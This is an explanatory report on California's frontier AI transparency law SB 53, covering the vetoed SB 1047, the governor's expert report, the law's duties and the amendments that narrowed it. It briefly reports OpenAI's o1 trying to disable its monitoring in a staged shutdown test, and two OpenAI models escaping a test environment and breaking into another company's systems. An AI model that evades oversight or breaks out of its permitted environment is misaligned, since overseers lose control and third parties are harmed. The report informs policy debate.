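# California's Frontier AI Safety Law (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act

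## Background: frontier AI models and California's first attempt at a law

On 29 September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires companies that build the most powerful AI models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects some of their employees who raise concerns. Newsom called it "first-in-the-nation" in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). It was the first state law aimed specifically at advanced AI systems, as Tran explained in *Governing Frontier AI* (2025), and Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. New York's legislature had already approved a similar bill, the Responsible AI Safety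 and Education (RAISE) Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet decided whether to sign it.

Critics thought California had given up too much in amending the bill. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, reported that late amendments had removed independent audits, cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed the duty to report a stolen model to cases where someone is hurt. The bill's author, the San Francisco Democrat Scott Wiener, had reason to compromise because Newsom had vetoed his first, much stricter bill exactly a year earlier.

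### Frontier models, training compute and model weights

A frontier model is a kind of foundation model, a model that learns from a broad body of data and can then be used for many purposes, such as drafting letters, writing software and answering questions about chemistry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, uses "frontier" for the most capable foundation models of the day. Its examples from March 2025 include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1.

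A statute needs a more precise definition of a frontier model than "most capable". In the archived copy of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the threshold is 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training and any later fine-tuning (further training on additional data). A cluster of machines performing 10^20 operations a second would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach that threshold.

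Legislators like this measure, known as training compute, partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts and so knows early whether the law will apply. Developers can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists, or count its users until it is released. There are also accepted methods for calculating training compute, and whoever runs the data center may be able to check the figure. Compute also tracks capability to some degree, since larger training runs account for much of the recent improvement in models.

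Training compute is still a rough proxy for danger. Better algorithms get the same performance out of less computing, some models now improve by computing longer when they answer, and compute doesn't measure how people will use the model. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compute should not stand alone and works best as an easy first filter for finding developers who deserve a closer look. SB 53 does add a second test for its heaviest duties, which apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This is in tension with Bommasani and colleagues' advice to avoid generic tests of company size, since a small firm can build an influential model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had done. They acknowledged, however, that a revenue test may suit a legislature that wants to spare start-ups.

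Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. A developer can keep the weights secret and sell access to the model, or publish them, as Meta did with Llama 3.3. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's involvement and train it further, for instance to stop it refusing dangerous requests, so a theft of weights can be serious before it has injured anyone. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that a stolen model would probably keep some safeguards at first, but that a thief with full control could "train those away".

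Legislators named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as potential harms in the findings that open SB 53. Loss of control means that a model acts harmfully outside any human's direct control. Much of the evidence for these risks came from the companies. Bommasani and colleagues reported that by mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The evidence for loss of control came from staged tests. In one test, researchers indicated to OpenAI's o1 that it would be shut down if it pursued its goal, and the model tried to disable its monitoring mechanism in 5% of cases.

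None of this proved that disaster was imminent, and Bommasani and colleagues did not claim it did. Experts disagreed on whether harm on a societal scale was months or decades away. Bommasani and colleagues argued for acting anyway, because policy can rest on prediction as well as on past harm. As an example, they noted that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. The comparison is generous to their argument, since the physics of a bomb was far better understood than the testing of AI models, which their report describes as "nascent and ad hoc".

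### SB 1047 and the veto

Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. It covered models trained using more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing, along with costly modifications of those models. It aimed to prevent "critical harm". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same scale of harm from a model acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a crime if a person did it; and other harms of comparable severity.

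Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. Before release, the developer would have had to run these tests and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. It could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General. Theft of model weights would have counted as an incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one had yet been harmed.

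The shutdown duty alarmed people who work with openly published models because they feared it would put a kill switch in software they had downloaded. The duty covered only copies that the developer controlled, as noted in *SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier version of the bill.

Liability gave the bill its force. The Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking the law and recover damages, including punitive damages. Where a violation caused death, injury or property loss, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the court could add a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million minimum, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could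 compare its safety protocol with those of rivals building similar models, so a company that fell behind its peers would have been exposed to liability.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, as Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Trade associations such as the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet also opposed it, and the San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organizations in formal opposition. Opponents usually argued that the bill would hold back innovation. Newsom had signaled some sympathy with that view before his decision, saying the bill would "have a chilling effect on the industry", as quoted in TheWrap's *Newsom Vetoes Artificial Intelligence 'Safety' Bill*.

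Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not distinguish between a model deployed in a high-risk setting and one doing "even the most basic functions". He wanted rules that were based on an empirical study of where AI capabilities were heading and could adapt as the technology changed.

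The objection that small models may be as dangerous as large ones implies that the bill covered too little, while the objection that it burdened harmless uses implies that it covered too much. The bill's text supported the complaint about small models, since the state could revise the compute threshold from 2027 but could lower the $100 million floor only by passing another law. Yet the law that Newsom signed a year later also starts at 10^26 operations, so it excludes small models too. The two bills differed more in what developers had to do and how much they could have to pay.

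Newsom still supported regulation in principle. "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", he wrote, and he called for clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He also accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not.

### The expert report and "trust but verify"

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three academics to help the state design such rules: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. According to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), they were to analyze the trajectory and risks of frontier models and develop "workable guardrails". Li ran an AI start-up and had vocally opposed SB 1047, as Fortune (2024)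 pointed out. The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and issued its final report on 17 June.

The report takes no position on any particular bill. It offers eight principles under the motto "trust but verify", which it supports largely with historical examples. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies paid for campaigns to cast doubt on the finding. Oil companies modeled global warming fairly accurately and told the public that the science was uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues argue that an AI developer also knows the most about its product's dangers and has commercial reasons to keep quiet, though they are careful not to accuse AI companies of the same motives. On this reasoning, a state should trust developers enough to draw on their expertise, but also make sure that somebody independent can verify their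 claims.

The report recommended that developers disclose more about where their training data comes from, how they manage risk, how they secure model weights, how they test models before release, and how people use the models afterwards. Disclosure was poor at the time. In a 2024 index, major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about measures to reduce risk and 15% for openness about effects after release. The report generally preferred publication to confidential filing with an agency, because journalists, academics and citizens are often the first to notice harm.

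A company can disclose only what it knows, however, so the report calls third-party assessment "essential". Outside evaluators are more numerous and varied than any company's own staff, and they need not depend on the company for money. But developers' terms of service often forbid safety research, so evaluators risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a safe harbor, a legal protection for good-faith research like the one security testers have. Some respondents to the draft doubted that the field was ready, because there were few agreed standards for evaluating a model.

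The report's discussion of whistleblowers focuses on a gap in existing law. Many protections cover only employees who report a violation of the law, but a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. The report therefore suggests that legislators consider protecting people who report risks in good faith. Legislators would also have to decide whether to include contractors, which would improve accountability but require companies to set up more reporting channels.

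The report recommends that the government run a system for reporting incidents after release, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. Similar systems in aviation and medicine collect reports of near misses as well as injuries. The report advises starting with a tightly defined set of harms, so that the agency does not miss important reports among trivial ones, and widening the criteria as the agency learns. It concedes that even mandatory systems suffer from underreporting and that reviewing the reports requires funding for staff.

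### Transparency, liability and licensing

The eight principles contain no new right to sue, no shutdown requirement and no approval step before release. They point toward a different kind of law from SB 1047, and much of the later argument about SB 53 depends on the differences between transparency, liability and licensing laws. A transparency law makes a company disclose what it is doing about a danger and penalizes it for nondisclosure or false statements, but largely leaves the choice of precautions to the company. A liability law makes a company pay when it breaches a legal duty and causes harm as a result. A licensing law forbids a company to build or sell a product until a regulator has approved it.

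SB 1047 combined transparency with liability. The version before the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection came close to a licensing scheme, although the committee insisted that it was not one. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model. The final text dropped this requirement and left the release decision to the developer, who would be liable in court if that decision was careless.

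SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. In *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill's approach as "very light-touch", and some opponents of the 2024 bill came to support it. According to Tran, they included Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Li, Chayes and Cuéllar said the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report. Legislators adopted versions of the report's proposals on disclosure, whistleblowers and incident reporting, but the final bill did not require any outside body to check a developer's claims. California returned to that part of the report's advice in 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813, a separate bill on independent assessments.

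## What SB 53 requires of AI developers

SB 53 mainly requires AI developers to write documents. Developers publish some and file others confidentially with the state, and the largest developers must also follow their published safety plans. These requirements apply to whoever trains a model, so a hospital or bank that only uses one has no duties under the law.

### Computing and revenue

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its compute threshold only to general-purpose models, so a system that only predicts protein shapes would probably fall outside the Act, however much computing went into it.

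A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or begun to train one, and has itself used or intends to use the threshold amount of computing power to do so. Because intended computing counts, coverage can begin on the first day of a training run, months before the model is finished. On a plain reading, a company that downloads another firm's frontier model and lightly fine-tunes it does not become a frontier developer.

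A frontier developer is classed as large, and so bears most of the duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. Revenue from products unrelated to AI also counts. A small laboratory inside a big corporation is therefore a large frontier developer. An independent start-up that passes $500 million in June keeps its lighter duties until the following January.

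### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Nearly every duty in the Act refers to catastrophic risk, which combines an amount of harm with a kind of conduct. The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, and it must come from a single incident. In that incident, the model must be doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
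- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The statute's definition requires both the harm and the conduct, although *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy think tank, lists them as alternatives. A model's escape from control would not meet the definition if the worst foreseeable result were $10 million in damage. The risk must also be foreseeable and material, and the developer must contribute materially to the harm by developing, storing, using or deploying the model. "Storing" covers the risk of keeping model weights where a thief could reach them.

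The Act excludes some risks even if the harm would be large enough. It excludes risks from information that a model gives out if people could find it in much the same form elsewhere, such as in a published chemistry textbook. The other source can't be a foundation model, so a developer can't rely on the fact that a rival's chatbot gives out the same information. The Act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage, so a stock market crash would not meet the definition by itself.

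The definition leaves out harms that build up over many incidents, such as thousands of small frauds. It also seems to leave out some very large crimes. If a gang used a model to write malicious software, directed the model at every step and caused $2 billion in damage, the model would arguably have had meaningful human supervision, in which case the attack would fall outside the category for cyberattacks.

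### The frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
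3. applying safeguards based on the results of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when changes to a model are substantial enough to require a new transparency report;
7. securing unreleased model weights against tampering or theft by insiders and outsiders;
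8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing the company internally so that staff carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

Such a plan centers on thresholds, safeguards and release decisions. For example, a developer might set a threshold at the point where a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. It would test each new model, and any that reached the threshold would need stronger filters or tighter access limits before release. The Act allows several tiers of threshold, with stricter safeguards at each higher tier.

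AI companies began publishing plans like this voluntarily in September 2023, before any state required them, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation group METR. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing them, and twelve had done so by December 2025. California's legislators acknowledged the practice in SB 53's opening findings but complained that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough. Other governments have made a similar choice, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, describes published safety frameworks as the center of an emerging consensus.

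Each large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. A developer that makes a material change doesn't need anyone's approval, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Since the 30 days run from the change, a developer could relax a safeguard without the public knowing for almost a month. SB 53 has no rule on which version binds the developer in the meantime.

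### No safety standard in the Act itself

None of the ten topics sets a safety level that a model must meet. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told legislators before the final vote that the bill prescribed no particular standards, and that developers would simply explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. A developer could perhaps address the topic of third parties by saying that it uses none. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, and it mentions developers "taking due care" only in its findings, which impose no duty.

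The framework has legal force because the Act requires the developer to comply with it. For example, a company might write that it will not release a model above its biological threshold until two outside laboratories have tested the safeguards. If it then releases one without that testing, it has broken state law as well as its own policy, and the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty. If the company had written only that it would "consider appropriate testing", the Attorney General would have very little to enforce. The Act therefore gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep the framework vague.

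The frameworks that companies have published suggest that this is a real problem. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines neared. But the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules on who makes decisions. SB 53 requires neither numerical thresholds nor independent audits, so a company can legally omit both. The index doesn't show that SB 53 made the frameworks vaguer, though, and the added detail suggests that the approaching deadlines did some good.

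A commitment is also hard to enforce if outsiders can't tell whether the company has kept it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom as conceding that the bill "does a little, not enough".

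Defenders of the law reply that a legislature would struggle to write a good standard while the technology is changing so fast. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the conservative think tank American Enterprise Institute (AEI), calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for this reason. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by letting companies design their own precautions while their disclosures provide evidence for later laws.

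This is a good argument for letting companies write the first draft of the rules, but it doesn't address the complaint about verification. Ziosi and colleagues say the approach also gives government bodies the power to check companies' claims, but SB 53 itself gives the state few ways to do so. The Office of Emergency Services, which normally coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes, receives reports, and the Attorney General can sue. The Act does not authorize either to inspect a model or order a test.

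Newsom's administration has since moved toward the critics' view. In November 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency recommended that California set baseline standards for all AI developers instead of leaving this to the companies, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The recommendation is a proposal for future legislation, and SB 53 still lets each developer set its own standards.

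### Transparency reports

A transparency report covers a particular model, rather than a company's general approach as the framework does. A frontier developer must publish one before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Sending a model to an outside laboratory mainly for evaluation does not count, so developers can have a model tested without first publishing a report.

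Every frontier developer has to publish the short form. It gives:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact the developer;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

A customer could find most of this on an ordinary product page, and none of it concerns catastrophic risk.

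A large frontier developer must also summarize in its report on a new model the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow the framework. Outsiders can then compare what the company promised with what it reports having done. If a company promises in its framework to test whether its models can help with biological weapons, and its report on a new model gives no result for such a test, a journalist or rival can ask why. However, outsiders see only the company's summary of its own assessments, and the Act does not require the company to include the underlying data.

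Companies that already publish a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and safety tests, can put the required information there instead of writing a separate report. SB 53 encourages disclosures that match or exceed the industry's best practice, but doesn't require them.

Because the report is tied to deployment, the public may learn nothing about a dangerous model while its developer is still training or testing it. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to narrow this gap after two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), OpenAI wanted the Act to cover frontier models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents.

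### Confidential summaries of internal use

A developer can use a model internally long before selling it, for instance to write software or help build the next model. SB 53 addresses internal use in both the framework and a separate filing. Each large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another "reasonable" schedule and informs the office in writing.

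Because the filing duty covers "any" assessment, it applies to assessments that exist but doesn't itself require a developer to carry one out. That requirement has to come from the developer's framework, which must describe how the company assesses internal risk and which the company must follow. A developer whose framework promised only one assessment a year might have little to file for most of the year.

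Developers submit the summaries through a secure portal, available from the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), that also accepts reports of critical safety incidents. Cal OES must limit access to staff who specifically need to see the summaries, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made internal-use assessments public.

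The office is likely to share very little of this information. The Act expressly allows it to pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the Governor and federal agencies, but does not expressly allow the same for internal-use summaries. The office also does not have to include the summaries in its annual report. The public therefore depends on a small number of state employees to recognize a worrying summary and decide what to do about it, and the Act prescribes no next step.

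### False and misleading statements

SB 53 prohibits all frontier developers, large or small, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from misleading people about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. These prohibitions are not limited to the documents the Act requires, so on their face they also cover blog posts and executives' interviews.

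A developer has a defense if its statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely claimed that a model could not help build a weapon, but had no test results to support the claim, might meet the first condition but not the second. The same claim would probably be protected if careful tests had missed the danger. The defense matters because tests in this field are immature and an honest developer will sometimes be wrong.

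The rule also discourages a company from publishing a framework and then ignoring it, since the company could be liable both for breaking the framework and for claiming to have followed it. It doesn't require a company to disclose a danger, but an omission that makes another statement misleading could still be a violation.

### Three invented firms

Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar are independent AI companies. Alder trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations and had $120 million in revenue last year. Birch used as much computing and had $800 million in revenue. Cedar trained its model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10^25.

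Alder and Birch are both frontier developers, and Birch is a large one. Cedar's original training run was below the threshold, but fine-tuning brings its total to 1.1 × 10^26, so it has also built a frontier model. If Cedar planned the fine-tuning from the outset, it was a frontier developer when the first run began. If it released the model before fine-tuning, that release did not require a transparency report, but releasing the fine-tuned version does. Cedar's remaining duties depend on its revenue.

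| Duty or consequence | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes | Only if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Publish the short transparency report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to the report | No | Yes | Only if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| File summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes | Only if revenue exceeds $500 million |
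| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid false statements about following its framework | No | Yes | Only if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Respect the ban on retaliating against covered employees | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Face the Act's civil penalty for violations | No | Yes | Only if revenue exceeds $500 million |

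Alder would break the law if it released its model without a transparency report or lied about the model's dangers, but, as the last row shows, it would not face a fine under SB 53 for doing so. The section on civil penalties, which lets the Attorney General seek up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large frontier developers, and the law firm O'Melveny also describes the penalty as one that those developers face. Alder could still be sued under the whistleblower rules and would be subject to whatever remedies other laws provide.

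This may be a reasonable way to spare a small company, but it fits awkwardly with the purpose of the compute threshold. Alder's model took as much computing as Birch's and could be just as capable. If a much larger company bought Alder, the combined revenue would make Alder a large frontier developer without any change to the model.

### Redactions and trade secrets

Developers may redact documents they publish under SB 53 where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the kind of information they removed and justify the removal, as far as they can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full text for five years.

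Some of this secrecy is sensible. The framework has to cover how a company protects unreleased model weights, and publishing the full details would help anyone planning to steal them. Exact details of a biological test could show an attacker which questions a model's filters miss. Companies also spend heavily on testing methods and may be less willing to develop or describe them if competitors can copy them. Legislators made a related argument for keeping incident reports, internal-use assessments and whistleblower reports out of public records, finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

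The developer makes the first judgment about which redactions are necessary, and SB 53 gives no official a specific right to see the redacted text. The San Francisco Public Press contrasted this with the 2024 bill, which would have given the Attorney General access to unredacted plans. Readers may not be able to tell whether a company has redacted a real trade secret or an embarrassing weakness. The five-year rule helps somewhat because it preserves the text in case the Attorney General sues and seeks it as evidence. But the Attorney General would usually need some reason to sue, and that reason might be in the redacted text.

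The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no disclosure at all would be better than redactions that companies had to explain, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Readers have few other ways to tell whether a company has removed a password or an entire risk assessment, so dropping the explanations would make the rule much easier to abuse.

The arguments for secrecy mostly concern publication. They are weaker against letting a few officials read the full text in confidence, as the Act already does with summaries of internal-use risk. A developer could answer that every extra copy gives hackers another target, and that documents can be stolen from state agencies too. That might justify limiting officials to inspecting the full text at the company's offices, but not denying them any right to see it.

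### State reports and CalCompute

From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to report each year to the Legislature and the Governor on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for reports from covered employees. Both reports must combine the information, remove names, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because the law covers so few companies, a detailed account of a single incident might identify the developer, but legislators would learn very little from a bare count of incidents.

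By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider thresholds used elsewhere, advice from academics, industry and the open-source community, and whether a company could tell in advance that the law would apply to it. It should also favor simple definitions that outsiders can verify. As the Future of Privacy Forum points out, the department can only recommend changes, and only the Legislature can adopt them. The threshold will therefore stay at 10^26 operations until legislators change it, even if better algorithms allow dangerous models to be trained with fewer.

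SB 53 also includes a plan for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster that would give researchers access to the kind of computing power that large AI companies buy. A 14-member group of academics, labor representatives, public-interest advocates and technical experts would design the cluster, which would preferably be established within the University of California, and estimate its cost. The group's report is due by 1 January 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only once the Legislature provides money. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, was still seeking that money in May 2026. In August, California's register of reports owed to the Legislature listed the deadline but no filed report (*Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*).

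### The companies covered in late 2026

At least five companies are large frontier developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The San Francisco Public Press identified them in September 2025 using the law's compute and revenue thresholds. What the companies have published since then is consistent with that list. Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its compliance plan, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found new or updated frameworks from all five, counting Google DeepMind's framework as Google's.

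The full list could be longer. Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA easily pass the revenue test, and METR included all three among the twelve companies with published safety policies. But a company can publish a policy voluntarily without having trained a model above 10^26 operations. METR's list also includes smaller or foreign developers such as Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. A company doesn't have to be based in California to count as a frontier developer, although enforcing the law against one with no business in the state would be difficult.

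The San Francisco Public Press went further and reported that only the five companies were subject to any regulation under the law, but a firm like Alder would have duties too. It is hard to tell from outside whether any such firm exists, because SB 53 doesn't require frontier developers to register and the Cal OES page for submitting reports doesn't list them. Revenue is often public, but the amount of computing used to develop a model often isn't, so a developer near the threshold may be the only one that knows whether the law applies to it.

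## What was cut from the bill before it passed

SB 53 was at its strictest for about seven weeks in the summer of 2025. On 28 May the Senate voted 37 to 0 for a modest bill that protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned the CalCompute cluster. Wiener added the transparency rules on 8 July, three weeks after Newsom's experts published their report, and an Assembly committee toughened them the following week. Amendments on 29 August and 5 September then removed much of what the committee had added, but the law is still much stronger than the bill the Senate passed in May.

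### The July text

Wiener's draft of 8 July did not require audits and left the amount of the fine blank. At a hearing on 16 July, he agreed to add an audit requirement and specify the fine. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued for audits, comparing self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. It noted that New York's legislature had voted for audits and that Newsom's experts had called outside assessment essential.

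The amended bill would have required each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have checked whether the developer had substantially complied with its safety protocol, the bill's earlier name for the frontier AI framework. The auditor would also have identified any part of the protocol too unclear to check, giving companies a reason not to write vague promises. The Attorney General would have received a summary.

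The committee chose 2030 as the start date for the audits because AI auditing was a young industry that needed time to grow. This late start limits what the state lost when legislators removed the requirement, since no auditor would have examined a developer's conduct in 2026 anyway.

In its July amendments, the privacy committee also widened the definition of catastrophic risk by lowering its threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had told Wiener at a hearing that a hundred "seems like a lot". Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, later explained, "We had to pick a number." The San Francisco Public Press, which reported both remarks, incorrectly dated the change to 5 September.

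### The amendments of 29 August and 5 September

The bill went next to the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Twice a year, this committee decides in private which bills in its "suspense file" will reach the full Assembly. It released SB 53 on 29 August by 11 votes to 1, after removing the audits and raising the revenue threshold. The new text appeared on 2 September. Three days later the Assembly amended the bill again, rewriting most of the transparency rules.

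| Provision | July text | Final text | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None | 29 August |
| Revenue threshold for the full duties | $100 million | $500 million | 29 August |
| Attorney General's rulemaking power | Could redefine "large developer" by regulation | None; the Department of Technology recommends changes to the Legislature | 5 September |
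| Incidents that developers must report | Included any theft of model weights and a model's first crossing of a danger threshold | Theft counts only if it leads to death or injury; crossing a threshold does not count | 5 September |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, for repeating the most serious kind of violation | $1 million for any violation | 5 September |
| Contractors | Protected as whistleblowers | Not protected | 5 September |
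| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published on the developer's website | Confidential summaries sent to the Office of Emergency Services | 5 September |

In its 11 September analysis, the privacy committee listed all of these among thirteen changes that had narrowed the bill. Another change stops cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco, where several of the companies are based, can't add stricter rules.

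Some of the gaps in the final definition of catastrophic risk also date from 5 September. The July text counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which could have covered thousands of small frauds if they belonged to one scheme. That text also covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", even if people directed the model at every step.

Developers also have to disclose less about each decision to release a model. According to the marked-up text of the amendments, the earlier version would have required a large developer to explain why it decided to release a model and what limitations its risk assessments had. The developer would also have had to disclose how long outside evaluators had with the model, whether they were independent, and what it forbade them to tell the public or the government. The final version instead requires a summary, which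 might not show whether an evaluator had two days with the model or two months.

The July text also covered smaller models. It applied to all of a large developer's foundation models, although the developer could exclude those that could not pose a serious catastrophic risk if it explained how it did so. The final text applies only to models above the compute threshold.

The September amendments also extended the law in a few places. A frontier developer with less than $100 million in revenue had no transparency or reporting duties under the July text, but has the lighter duties under the final law. The revenue test now counts affiliates' revenue as well. Companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million benefited most. Alder, the invented firm with $120 million in revenue, would have had all the duties of a large developer under the July text, but only the lighter duties under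 the final law.

### The final votes

The bill went back to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which approved it 12 to 1 on 11 September (*Assembly Committee Rollcalls*, 2025). The full Assembly passed it 59 to 7 the next day, with 14 members not voting, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 29 to 8 on 13 September (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025).

Other sources give different figures for the Assembly vote. The San Francisco Public Press reported 57 to 7, and a Senate floor analysis gave 45 to 7 with a note that the roll call was not yet available. All three counts have seven votes against. The lower figures may be early tallies that missed members who added their votes later.

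SB 53 did better in the Assembly than SB 1047, which had passed there 48 to 16, and about as well in the Senate, where it received eight more votes than the 21 it needed. The July version had also passed the privacy committee with no votes against. Wiener may still have needed the cuts to keep some legislators' support, but the governor's signature was probably harder to secure.

### The talks and what each side wanted

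Mebust told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions involving the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said that Anthropic provided technical assistance and that Wiener held talks with the trade association TechNet.

Wiener said on 17 September, five days after the Assembly vote, that he could not recall many details of the amendments. When the newspaper asked his staff why legislators had made them and who had worked on particular lines, a spokesperson replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions." The privacy committee said the amendments were made "to address opposition concerns", but did not say whose concerns had led to which change. It is therefore unclear who asked for the audits to be removed, or whether anyone offered Wiener something in return.

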